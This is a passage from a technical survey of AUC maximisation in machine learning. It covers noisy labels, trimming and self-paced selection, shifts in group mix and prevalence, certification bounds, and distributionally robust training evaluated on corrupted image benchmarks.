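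Gu and colleagues flipped labels in a way that favours their method. They fitted a separating plane to the training data and flipped labels only among examples far from it. A wrong label on such a clear case causes an unusually large loss, which makes it easy to detect, and does unusual harm to ordinary training. The noisy ranking is safe when mistakes are random within each class or concentrate on ambiguous inputs, but here they concentrate on unambiguous ones. Human annotators' mistakes would probably be harder to find and less damaging, so the gains in the table are likely to be near the upper end of what the method would achieve with human labels.

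The most important setting is the maximum value of λ. With 20% of examples poisoned, raising the maximum first increased AUC by adding more good examples to training, then lowered it by adding bad ones. Choosing a good maximum therefore means guessing the share of bad examples. Some combinations of λ and μ gave no result because the method selected only positives or only negatives.

### Trimming both ends of the ranking

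Learning from noisy labels, positive-unlabelled data and multi-instance data all reduce to maximising AUC between two contaminated sets, so one method can serve all three. Xie and colleagues maximise the reversed partial AUC, which drops the lowest-scoring share β of the set labelled positive and the highest-scoring share α of the set labelled negative, then computes AUC on the rest. The two-way partial AUC does the opposite, keeping only the lowest-scoring positives and the highest-scoring negatives.

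In the seven-example dataset, β = 1/3 drops the positive at 0.4 and α = 1/4 drops the negative at 0.6. Those two form the only misranked pair, so the reversed partial AUC is 1. For any loss that never increases with the margin, trimming the lowest-scoring positives and highest-scoring negatives discards the examples with the largest average losses in each class. Discarding high-loss examples is a common technique for noisy labels in ordinary classification. Unlike the self-paced method, trimming sets the fraction to discard separately for each class and keeps it fixed throughout training.

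Unlabelled data can serve as a third set. Comparing positives with unlabelled examples gives one AUC risk, and comparing unlabelled examples with negatives gives another. The two risks add up to the true risk plus ½ at any prevalence, so they can be used without knowing the prevalence.

Trimming helps only slightly on ordinary noisy labels. Across the 18 noise settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it beat the plain hinge loss by 0.8 points on average, with gains ranging from 0 to 1.8 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain shrank from 1.0 point when 20% of the labels in each class were wrong to 0.1 when 40% were. At 40%, the barrier hinge loss did better than either (78.3 against 76.5).

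Trimming helped much more when few examples had labels. The table gives test AUC in percent on positive-unlabelled versions of CIFAR-10. The comparison method, SAMULT, also treats the unlabelled examples as negatives but drops none of them, so the difference approximates the effect of trimming.

| Share of positives | 5% labelled, no trimming | 5% labelled, trimmed | 10% labelled, no trimming | 10% labelled, trimmed |
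|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56.9 ± 7.1 | 76.6 ± 7.9 | 81.4 ± 1.8 | 86.7 ± 0.7 |
| 30% | 58.9 ± 7.7 | 73.5 ± 8.7 | 78.0 ± 2.2 | 82.7 ± 1.9 |
| 40% | 51.9 ± 6.6 | 65.4 ± 9.3 | 72.5 ± 3.7 | 76.9 ± 5.1 |

Dropping the highest-scoring unlabelled examples works because they are the most likely to be hidden positives. Trimming also helped when a few noisy labels accompanied the unlabelled data. With 5% of MNIST labelled and 30% of those labels wrong, the trimmed method reached 95.2 and the best alternative 83.9. With 10% labelled, the two were within 0.1 points.

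Trimming also did well on five small multi-instance datasets. On one of them, fox, the trimmed method scored 90.4, while the best of seven other methods scored 73.3. Gaps that large on small datasets should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

Xie and colleagues also tested a self-paced AUC method, different from the one by Gu and colleagues. On the harder images of CIFAR-10, its AUC was between 30 and 40 in all nine noise settings, which is worse than random scoring. Xie and colleagues suspect that the method's assumptions about how the data arise do not hold for these images. Selecting examples by loss could also produce such a result if the model starts out ranking the classes backwards, because the mislabelled examples then have small losses and the method keeps them.

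Xie and colleagues tested how much the settings matter by training on 5% of CIFAR-100 with 35% of each set mislabelled. Trimming consistently beat full AUC at the shares they tried. The best share to trim was close to the true 35%, and performance declined only slowly above it, so they advise overestimating the noise rate when it is unknown.

### When the group labels are wrong

Labels for a person's group can also be noisy. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, consider models that should rank equally well for groups defined by, for example, gender or age. They compute an AUC for each pairing of one group's positives with the same or another group's negatives. Training then maximises overall AUC under the constraint that no group AUC exceeds it. Since the overall AUC is a weighted average of the group AUCs, the constraint forces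 them all to be equal.

If some group labels are wrong, the constraint may hold for the recorded groups and fail for the real ones. Wu and colleagues therefore require it to hold for the worst reweighting of the pairs within a distance γ of the recorded groups, an example of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). This prepares the model for any group assignment that the noise could be hiding, without discarding suspect examples. A safe value for γ is the share of pairs in which at least one group label is wrong, which is 19% if each label is wrong independently with probability 10%.

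The user has to supply γ. For face images, Wu and colleagues estimated it at 2% by using CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, to check whether each image fits a caption naming its recorded group. For tabular data, they chose γ from five values between 0.1 and 0.5.

On Adult, an income dataset, with half of the gender labels flipped, the largest gap between a group's AUC and the overall AUC was 0.032, compared with 0.037 for the two other fairness methods and 0.077 for plain AUC training. Overall AUC was 0.898, against 0.913 for plain training. But gender has two values in this dataset, so flipping half of the labels at random leaves no information about it. Much of the reduction in the gap must therefore come from something other than the recorded groups.

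### Rare positives mistaken for noise

Every method that selects examples by loss confuses hard examples with mislabelled ones, and this does the most harm in the rare class. Someone who knew that 99 of the 199 examples labelled positive were wrong could drop the 99 with the lowest scores. If scores within each true class are normally distributed with equal spread, then at a clean AUC of 0.95 this removes about 87 mislabelled examples and 12 real positives, and raises the purity π of the remaining examples from 0.50 to 0.88. At a clean AUC of 0.70, it removes about 64 mislabelled examples and 35 real positives, and the purity reaches only 0.65.

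When the labels are correct, trimming only does harm. Under the same assumptions and an AUC of 0.95, the lowest-scoring fifth of the positives accounts for about four fifths of all misranked pairs, so dropping it prevents training from correcting most of the errors it still could. The dropped positives may also share a trait, such as an unusual form of a disease that looks benign, which the model would then never learn to recognise.

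The advice to guess high therefore does not carry over to rare positives. Xie and colleagues tested it with 35% of each set wrong, and the four datasets to which Gu and colleagues added noise were at least 21% positive. Gu and colleagues also ran their method, without added noise, on four datasets with between 95 and 999 negatives per positive. Its AUC matched or exceeded that of the same network trained on all examples, for example 0.990 against 0.976 on the poker dataset. Self-paced selection thus need not harm rare classes when its final λ is well chosen, but these experiments did not test whether it can separate rare positives from wrong labels.

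The balance term also causes problems when the label errors are one-sided. In the example with 99 false positives, half of the positive labels are wrong and all of the negative labels are right. A term that pulls the admitted shares of the two classes together must then either keep many false positives or discard many correct negatives, starting with the highest-scoring ones, which are the most useful for training. Using a separate share for each class avoids this. Even when annotators miss many positives, α can stay near zero, because missed positives among thousands of negatives barely weaken the signal.

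A noisy validation set can help choose the shares if the mistakes are random within each class, but with few positives it can detect only large differences. Checking labels by hand may be less work. In the example, an expert would check only the 99 lowest-scoring of the 199 examples labelled positive, and would find most of the mislabelled ones while keeping the 12 real positives among the 99.

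## How different distribution shifts change AUC

Even with correct labels, a model can fail if the data change after training. A fixed scorer's AUC depends only on how its scores are distributed among positives and among negatives. The best possible ranking depends on the density ratio, which is how many times more common an input is among positives than among negatives. A shift can therefore lower a fixed scorer's AUC and can also change which ranking is best. The table covers four common shifts.

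| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | AUC of a fixed scorer | Best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | Share of positives | Inputs within each class | Same | Same |
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | η(x), the probability that x is positive | Can change | Same |
| Positive shift | Inputs among positives | Inputs among negatives | Can change | Can change |
| Group-mixture shift | Share of data from each group | Data within each group | Can change | Same if the input reveals the group, otherwise can change |

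### Prevalence shift

Prevalence shift does not change AUC, but it can change accuracy. In *OpenworldAUC* (2025), Hua, Xu and colleagues study image models that must recognise familiar classes and detect images from new ones. They show that overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on familiar and new images, weighted by how common each is. Overall accuracy rises as familiar images become more common, while the AUC for telling familiar images from new ones stays the same.

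Decisions made with a threshold can get worse even when AUC is stable. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* shows that the AUC of a calibrated model is its accuracy averaged over many prevalences, with weights determined by the model's own scores. AUC can therefore favour a model that does well at prevalences that never occur in the clinic.

### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others less, but each input x keeps the same probability η(x) of being positive. Medical statisticians call this a change of case-mix, as *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) explains. The best ranking orders inputs by η(x), so it does not change, but its AUC can still fall.

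In an example from *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2020), a single predictor X has a standard normal distribution and the true risk is 1/(1 + e^(−X)). A model that outputs exactly this risk has an AUC of 0.740. In a new population where X has half the spread and the risk formula still holds, the same model has an AUC of 0.641. The AUC falls because the patients are more alike, so fewer pairs are easy to rank. No other scorer could do better in this population, because the model still outputs the true risk.

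A weaker link between X and the outcome can lower the AUC by the same amount. If X keeps its original spread but the true risk becomes 1/(1 + e^(−X/2)), the AUC is again 0.641. To tell the two cases apart, Sadatsafavi and colleagues compute the AUC that the new population would have if the predicted risks were right. They weight each patient as a positive by the predicted risk and as a negative by one minus that risk. For the narrower population this gives 0.641, matching the observed AUC, so the drop comes from the case-mix. For the weaker link it gives 0.740, above the observed 0.641, so the model's predicted risks are wrong.

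Narrowing the population also lowers AUC outside medicine. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) reports a geographical example in which distance to the nearest geological fault predicts where points occur with an AUC of 0.89 over a whole study area. Restricting the area to within 20 km of a fault lowers the AUC to 0.79.

For a restricted model, covariate shift can also change which of the available rankings is best. Suppose x takes the values 0, 1 and 2, with η equal to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and the model is f(x) = θx. The model can only rank inputs in increasing or decreasing order of x, so it can never rank x = 1 highest. The first row of the table gives the training population, and the second gives the population the model is used on.

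| Shares of x = 0, 1, 2 | Upward ranking | Downward ranking | Best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.669 | 0.331 | 0.706 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.473 | 0.527 | 0.635 |

Training produces the upward ranking, which is worse than chance after the shift. This happens with both a pairwise loss and cross-entropy, because they fit the inputs that are common in training. A more flexible model could learn the right order, but only if the training data contain enough of the inputs that later become common.

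The standard correction weights each training example by how common its input is in the test population relative to the training population (*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, 2020). For a pairwise loss, the weight of a pair is the product of its two examples' weights. Estimating these weights requires unlabelled test data.

### Positive shift

In a positive shift, the distribution of inputs changes among positives but not among negatives. Positives often change faster than negatives. *AUC Maximization under Positive Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues) gives the example of network intrusion, where attackers keep changing their methods while ordinary traffic stays much the same. Its other examples are new pathogens in medical diagnosis and new kinds of defect in factory inspection.

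The importance weights for covariate shift fail here because η(x) changes. Suppose network traffic comes in three types. Type 1 makes up 90% of harmless traffic, and types 2 and 3 make up 5% each. In the training data, 15% of attacks are of type 1, 85% are of type 2, and none are of type 3. The best ranking, from most to least suspicious, is therefore type 2, type 1, type 3, and its AUC on the training data is 0.904.

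Now suppose that half of all attacks are a new kind that always appears as type 3. The old ranking puts these attacks at the bottom, and its AUC falls to 0.464. The best ranking for the new data is type 3, then type 2, then type 1, with an AUC of 0.914. The task is as easy as before if the training data include the new attacks. The old data don't include them, so a model trained on those data can't learn the new ranking, whichever loss function it uses.

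For a fixed scorer the effect is simple to calculate. If a share λ of the positives is new, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{old positives}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{new positives}}.$$

In the example, the scorer has an AUC of 0.904 on old attacks and 0.025 on new ones. Kumagai and colleagues estimate the new ranking from unlabelled test data. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* describes a later method that does the same for covariate shift.

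### Group-mixture shift and the pooled AUC

Many datasets pool several groups, such as hospitals or types of image corruption. Let group g make up a share $q_g$ of the data and have prevalence $p_g$, and let p be the overall prevalence. Group g then supplies a share $u_g = q_g p_g / p$ of all positives and a share $v_g = q_g(1-p_g)/(1-p)$ of all negatives. A random pair takes its positive from group g and its negative from group h with probability $u_g v_h$. If $A_{gh}$ is the probability that a random positive from g outscores a random negative from h, the pooled AUC is

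$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{g}\sum_{h} u_g\, v_h\, A_{gh}.$$

The terms with g = h are the AUCs within each group, and the others compare examples across groups. With K groups of equal size and prevalence, cross-group pairs make up 1 − 1/K of all pairs, which is half for two groups and 93% for fifteen. Averaging the within-group AUCs omits these pairs, so it does not give the pooled AUC, as *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out.

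Good AUCs within groups are weak evidence that the cross-group terms are good too. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a model on records of US defendants, with people who did not reoffend as the positives. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a white defendant who did in only 60.4% of pairs, against 81.3% with the groups reversed. RankBoost, which optimises the ranking directly, gave nearly the same cross-group figures, 59.9% and 82.7%.

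The pooled AUC can also overstate or understate discrimination within subgroups. The spatial study gives an artificial example with an AUC of 0.73 overall but only 0.47 and 0.50 in its two halves. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on removing sensitive information from a model's internal representations, warns that an overall AUC of 0.5 can hide good discrimination within subgroups.

#### A case from chest X-rays

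In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network with cross-entropy on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUC was higher on held-out images from both sources together (0.931) than on those from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) or the NIH alone (0.733).

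With these prevalences and test-set sizes, about 73% of positive-negative pairs match a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative. By the formula, the network must have ordered about 98% of those pairs correctly to reach the pooled AUC of 0.931. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. The network could easily use this rule, since a separate network identified the source of over 99.9% of the images from these two sites. On X-rays from Indiana, which were not in the training data, the first network's AUC was 0.815.

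Zech and colleagues then varied only the pneumonia prevalences in training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. With 5% prevalence at both sources, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out data from those sources and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on held-out data and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana set has only 39 positives, so its AUCs are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, but the drop from 0.899 to 0.641 is much larger.

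An AUC loss on the pooled data would reward the same shortcut, because it includes those cross-hospital pairs. Forming pairs only within each hospital would remove the reward, since adding a constant to all of one hospital's scores does not change the margin of any pair within that hospital. Zech and colleagues did not test this.

### A score that wins in every group and loses overall

A score can have a higher AUC than another in every group but a lower AUC on some mix of those groups. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives a simple example.

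Take three groups, each half positive. Score A gives negatives and positives 4 and 5 in group 1, 8 and 9 in group 2, and 12 and 13 in group 3. Its AUC is 1 within every group. Across groups, the example from the higher-numbered group always scores higher, whatever its class. Cross-group pairs are therefore right half of the time, and the pooled AUC is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_A = \sum_g q_g^2 + \tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_g q_g^2\Big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sum_g q_g^2.$$

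Score B assigns 0 to every negative. It assigns 1 to each positive with probability 17/24 and −1 otherwise, regardless of group, so its AUC is 17/24, or 0.708, for every mix of groups.

| Mix of groups | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| One group only | 1.000 | 0.708 |
| Two groups, half each | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| Three groups, a third each | 0.667 | 0.708 |

The even split is the worst two-group mix for A, so A has a higher AUC than B in each group and in every mix of two groups, but a lower AUC when all three groups are equally common. Starting from a population with only one group, about 43% of the data must come from the other two before B's AUC matches A's. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that for any number of groups K and any m below K, there are two scores A and B such that A has the higher AUC on every mix of up to m groups and the lower AUC on the even mix of all K.

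Score A fails because its scores are offset by different amounts in different groups. Subtracting each group's offset would give it a perfect AUC on every mix. Real scores can have similar offsets. A language model's probability for a whole answer tends to be lower when the answer is longer, so all the answers in a long-answer task may look more uncertain.

### How often real comparisons reverse

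Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals in two sets of saved scores. None of the scores came from training on an AUC loss, so the results do not show whether AUC training makes reversals more or less likely.

The first set uses ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, was run on 1,000 photographs with 15 corruption types at three severities. The positives are the images it misclassified, and the scores are four measures of its confidence. The four measures form six pairs, which gives 18 comparisons across the three severities. The prevalence of errors ranged from 24.7% on slightly brightened images to 93.0% on images with severe impulse noise.

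The winner of each comparison was picked on one set of photographs, then tested on another to see whether it still won on every possible mix of corruptions. When the corruptions were grouped into four families, 15 of the 18 winners won in every family, and the test certified all 15. When the 15 corruption types were treated as separate groups, 14 winners won in every group. The test certified 10 of these, was inconclusive for 3, and found that the other lost by at least 0.05 on some mix.

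The unresolved cases reflect the difficulty of checking every mix. Deciding exactly whether one score wins on all of them is coNP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for many groups. For 15 groups, Movahhedrad and colleagues instead evaluate a grid of mixes whose shares are multiples of 1/m, and correct for the mixes in between. If the smallest lead on the grid is $\gamma_m$ and the largest lead within any single group is b, the smallest lead on any mix is at least

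$$\frac{m\gamma_m - b}{m-1}.$$

In the three-group example with m = 2, the smallest lead on the grid is 0.042 and b is 0.292, so the guaranteed lead is −0.208. A wins at every point on the grid, which suggests that it always wins, but the corrected bound correctly does not guarantee this. The grids for ImageNet-C went up to only m = 4.

#### Language models and rank alignment

The second set has 11,019 answers from Stable LM 2 12B, an open-weight language model, on four tasks: exam questions, conversations about a story, school mathematics and trivia. The positives are wrong answers, and the scores come from 35 published methods of measuring the model's uncertainty. Among the 595 pairs of methods, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs on the held-out half of the answers, but in 66 of these it lost on some mix of the tasks.

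Rank alignment removed all 66 reversals. It replaces each score with its percentile within its own task, which keeps the order inside the task and removes differences in scale between tasks. It works because AUC depends on the average percentile of the positives. If R is that average over the whole pool, written as a fraction, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{R - p/2}{1-p}.$$

In the seven-example dataset, the positives have percentiles of 0.500, 0.786 and 0.929, so R is 0.738 and the AUC is 0.917, as before. After alignment, each example has the same percentile in the pool as in its own task, whatever the mix. A method that beats another on every task therefore gives the positives of every task a higher average percentile, and so has a higher R on every mix.

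Even after alignment, the winner still depended on the mix in 347 of the 595 pairs, because different methods were best on different tasks. Alignment also requires knowing each example's group when the model is in use, and it discards real differences in risk between groups. For the X-rays, it would remove the information that a Mount Sinai patient is far more likely to have pneumonia, which is useful if a single list ranks patients from both places.

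The 66 reversals are weaker evidence than they first appear. On the story task, the benchmark accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly, and a more lenient rule changed 676 of the 2,000 labels. In the first half of the data, 238 pairs had a winner on all four tasks, and 62 of these reversed on some mix. With the same mixes on the held-out half, 55 of the 62 reversals held under the original labels, but only 13 held under all three definitions of a correct answer. Every reversal also appeared on some mix of just two tasks, so the three-group trap did not occur in practice.

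A smaller test with Qwen3-1.7B, another open-weight model, compared seven methods. In four pairs, one method won on every task, and one of these pairs reversed, by 0.037. Alignment reduced the reversal to 0.026, with a 95% interval that included zero. The vision results did not change with alignment.

### Certifying AUC against any drift

A guarantee over mixes of groups assumes that the data within each group do not change. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption and bounds the worst performance over all distributions within a set Hellinger distance ρ of the original. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound needs only the mean and variance of a bounded loss on the original data, so it works for any model.

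For AUC, the loss can be the 0-1 loss of a positive-negative pair. Its mean is e = 1 − AUC, and without ties its variance is e(1 − e). Substituting these into the bound, with a = 1 − ρ², gives

$$1-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \Big(a\sqrt{e} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-e}\Big)^2,$$

where ρ is the distance between the old and new distributions of pairs, and a must be at least √e.

An AUC of 0.95 can fall no lower than 0.871 when ρ is 0.1, and no lower than 0.762 when ρ is 0.2. If the scores in both classes are normal with equal spread, moving the positives 0.28 standard deviations closer to the negatives is a drift of ρ = 0.1, but it lowers the AUC only to 0.926. The certificate's value of 0.871 is lower because it allows for the most damaging drift of that size.

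The bound is too conservative to be much use for choosing between scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues adapted it to the difference between two AUCs and applied it to ten cases in which the order of the AUCs had reversed. All ten intervals included zero, and several ran from almost −1 to almost 1. The results are much more precise when we know that only the mix can change.

Those sharper answers apply to the saved examples, but extending them to the population takes a lot of data. In simulations of the three-group example, intervals that allow for sampling error confirmed the reversal in 32 of 500 runs with 8,000 examples per group and in all 500 runs with 32,000.

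### Choosing a model by validation AUC

Practitioners usually use validation AUC to choose a loss, a target margin, a warm-up length or when to stop training. Each of these choices is a comparison of fixed scores on the same labels, so the better candidate can change in the same way when the group mix changes. A candidate that leads by 0.01 on pooled validation data may lead only because of cross-group pairs that will be rarer in deployment.

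Pooled AUC also gives small groups little weight. If a group has 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, only 1% of all positive-negative pairs fall within it. If the group's own AUC falls from 0.9 to 0.7, those pairs lower the pooled AUC by only 0.002. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) measures the risk as the largest difference in a subgroup's AUC among all candidate models whose validation AUC is within a small margin of the best. A large difference means that validation AUC is not enough to determine which model is better for that subgroup.

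A team can check how its choice of model depends on the mix of groups without scoring any example again. Each candidate's $A_{gh}$ values, together with each group's prevalence, give its pooled AUC at any mix. With four hospitals, this takes 16 numbers per model and four prevalences. If the team knows roughly which mix to expect, it can compare the candidates at that mix and at nearby ones.

If each hospital ranks only its own patients, an average of the within-group AUCs is a better criterion than pooled AUC because the cross-group terms are irrelevant. Pooled AUC suits a single ranked list of patients from all the hospitals.

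None of these checks covers a positive shift. In the intrusion example, the ranking that puts the new attacks last would score higher on a validation set collected before they appeared.

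## Corrupted images and training against the worst case

The results on shift so far apply to any fixed scorer, whatever loss produced it, so they don't show whether AUC training makes a model more fragile than cross-entropy does. Most comparisons of the two losses can't show this either. For example, the sixteen-task comparison by Chen and colleagues tested models on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The most direct evidence comes from *DRAUC*, in which Dai, Xu and colleagues trained networks on clean, imbalanced images and tested them on distorted copies of the test images.

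### Clean training images, corrupted test images

For their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tasks, Dai and colleagues called half of the classes positive, then deleted positives at random until they made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the positives were four bird classes (2% of the images), six dog classes (3%) or twelve vehicle classes (6%). The corrupted test sets contain the ordinary test images with noise, blur and other distortions added at five strengths. The networks were ResNet20 and ResNet32, which have 20 and 32 layers.

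The table gives test AUC in percent on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Positives and network | CE, clean | AUC margin, clean | CE, corrupted | AUC margin, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet20 | 94.5 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Birds, ResNet32 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| Dogs, ResNet20 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 78.5 | 77.4 |
| Dogs, ResNet32 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 82.6 | 77.3 |
| Vehicles, ResNet20 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 87.5 | 82.4 |
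| Vehicles, ResNet32 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.3 | 81.1 |

The two losses score within 0.4 points of each other on clean vehicle images, but on corrupted ones the margin loss scores five points lower with both networks. Clean validation AUC would have given almost no indication of this gap.

Dai and colleagues report one figure per setting, without error bars, so small gaps are weak evidence of a difference. Only 200 of the 10,000 test photographs show birds, and the same 200 are used for every corruption. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the standard error on any one corruption is about 1.7 points for birds and 1.0 for vehicles. The margin loss's lead of less than a point on birds is therefore a tie, while the gap on vehicles is probably real. The dogs result depends heavily on the network, which suggests that these figures can vary by several points between training runs.

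CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show the effect of prevalence more cleanly, because only the number of positives changes. The next table shows how many points of AUC the margin loss gains over cross-entropy, averaged over both datasets and both networks.

| Prevalence in training | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead on clean test images | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lead on corrupted test images | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

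At 1% positives, the margin loss still leads cross-entropy on corrupted images, but by less than half as much as on clean images. On CIFAR-10 it scored 63.9 against 62.5 for cross-entropy with ResNet20, but 64.0 against 64.4 with ResNet32. With 10% positives or more, it has no advantage.

Across all 30 corrupted comparisons, including eight on handwritten digits, the margin loss beat cross-entropy in 13. (The clean and corrupted headings in the digit results appear to be swapped, since every method scores higher under "corrupted".) The evidence therefore does not show that AUC training is more robust in general, and the one large difference favours cross-entropy. Nobody has explained the vehicle result. Dai and colleagues do not list a cross-entropy warm-up among their settings, and Yuan and colleagues needed one on harder images, but the margin loss's AUC on clean images shows that its training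 did not stall here.

### A worst case that training can use

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data, so the result depends on how that distance is defined. The Hellinger certificate compares how probable the same inputs are under two distributions. Dai and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A changed image counts as the squared distance between its old and new pixel values, times its share of the data, and a changed label counts as infinite. The ball of radius ε around the training set therefore contains every dataset made by altering images with an average squared change of at most ε, so some images can change a lot if others stay the same.

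Applying this to pairs is awkward, because the most damaging change to one positive depends on what has happened to all the negatives. The min-max form of the AUC square loss removes the pairs, but it leaves four nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q}\;\min_{a,b}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[F],$$

where Q ranges over the ball, F is the loss on a single example, θ stands for the model's parameters, and a, b and α are the auxiliary numbers of the min-max form. Dai and colleagues know of no algorithm for a problem of this shape, so they replace it with a simpler one in four steps:

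1. With the model and Q fixed, F is convex in a and b and concave in α, so the order of those two inner problems does not matter. Swap them.
2. Choose a and b before Q and α instead of after. Choosing first can only make the minimum higher, so the new value is an upper bound on the old one.
3. Replace the limit ε with a price λ per unit of squared distance. By a duality theorem, the maximum over the ball equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λε plus the average, over training examples, of the worst loss net of that price.
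4. Choose λ before α as well, which again gives an upper bound.

The objective is then

$$\min_{\theta,a,b,\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'}\big[F(x')-\lambda\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^2\big]\Big\}.$$

The search for a worst-case version x′ now runs separately for each training image, so it can be done within an ordinary batch. The algorithm starts from the original image and takes ten gradient steps that increase the bracket. It then takes one step up in α and one step down in θ, a, b and λ. The gradient with respect to λ is ε minus the average squared distance that the images moved, so λ rises when that average is above ε and falls when it is below. Each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

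A low value of this objective guarantees a low worst-case loss if the inner search finds the true maximum, which ten gradient steps on a deep network may not do. The objective can also be high when the worst-case loss is low, because the bound may be loose. Step 2 is one source of this looseness. If the worst case lowers the scores of all positives together, their mean falls but a does not change with it, so the shift also counts as extra spread within the class.

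### Why rare positives are cheap to attack

Dai and colleagues found a weakness in this scheme with an example simple enough to work by hand. Take one positive at 0.99 and 99 negatives at 0.01, with each point's position as its score. Each point holds 1% of the probability. Suppose the points all move to the same place. The cheapest meeting point is their overall mean, 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, so the positive travels 0.9702 and each negative travels 0.0098. The cost is

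$$0.01\times 0.9702^2+0.99\times 0.0098^2 = p(1-p)\,(0.99-0.01)^2 = 0.0099\times 0.98^2\approx 0.0095.$$

(The paper prints 0.009702, which is 0.0099 × 0.98 without the square.) Every pair is now tied, so the AUC has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and any further move takes it to 0.

With equal classes, the same collapse would require an average squared shift of 0.25 × 0.98² = 0.24, about 25 times as much. A much smaller shift destroys the ranking in the imbalanced case because the positive makes up only 1% of the data, and moving it accounts for 99% of the squared shift. During training, the moved positive sits among the negatives and acts like a mislabelled example, and an AUC loss gives it half of the total weight.

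The remedy is a separate ball for each class, with radii ε₊ and ε₋ and with distances averaged within the class. Moving the lone positive by a distance d now costs d² instead of 0.01d². If both radii are 0.0095, each point can move by at most about 0.097 when the budget is spread evenly, which narrows the gap from 0.98 to 0.785 and leaves every pair in the right order. To keep the total budget at ε, Dai and colleagues set

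$$\epsilon_+ = k\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon_-=\frac{1-kp}{1-p}\,\epsilon,$$

and try values of k from 0.5 to 1.5.

Methods other than AUC maximisation also have this weakness. Ibrahim, Rozas and Gebraeel (2024) found in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* that robust classifiers that separate one class from all the others often struggle on imbalanced data. They instead trained on all classes jointly, which did better when the imbalance was severe.

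### What robust training gains and costs

The table gives test AUC in percent for ResNet32. The first number in each cell is for corrupted images and the second for clean ones.

| Task | CE | AUC margin | Robust AUC, one budget | Robust AUC, separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% positive | 64.4 / 66.1 | 64.0 / 68.9 | 65.4 / 67.1 | 65.5 / 68.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% positive | 86.9 / 95.6 | 85.7 / 95.2 | 90.6 / 94.9 | 90.2 / 94.3 |
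| CIFAR-100, 1% positive | 52.9 / 53.1 | 56.2 / 57.6 | 57.2 / 58.4 | 56.8 / 58.0 |
| Birds | 84.6 / 94.5 | 85.2 / 95.2 | 88.0 / 95.3 | 87.6 / 96.0 |
| Dogs | 82.6 / 94.3 | 77.3 / 93.2 | 85.8 / 94.4 | 84.6 / 94.0 |
| Vehicles | 86.3 / 97.8 | 81.1 / 97.6 | 88.3 / 97.4 | 88.5 / 97.7 |

On corrupted vehicles, the version with separate budgets beat the margin loss by 7.3 points and cross-entropy by 2.2. It beat cross-entropy in all 30 corrupted comparisons, by 2.2 points on average, a gain consistent enough to be convincing even without error bars. Dai and colleagues took their validation images from the original training sets, so they did not tune the settings to the corruptions.

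Robust training lowers AUC on clean images slightly, mainly when positives are less rare. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet20, clean AUC at 10% positives was 92.3 with cross-entropy and 90.3 with separate budgets. At 20% positives, it was 95.7 and 93.8. At 1% positives, clean AUC was higher than with cross-entropy, because the robust method keeps most of the margin loss's advantage there.

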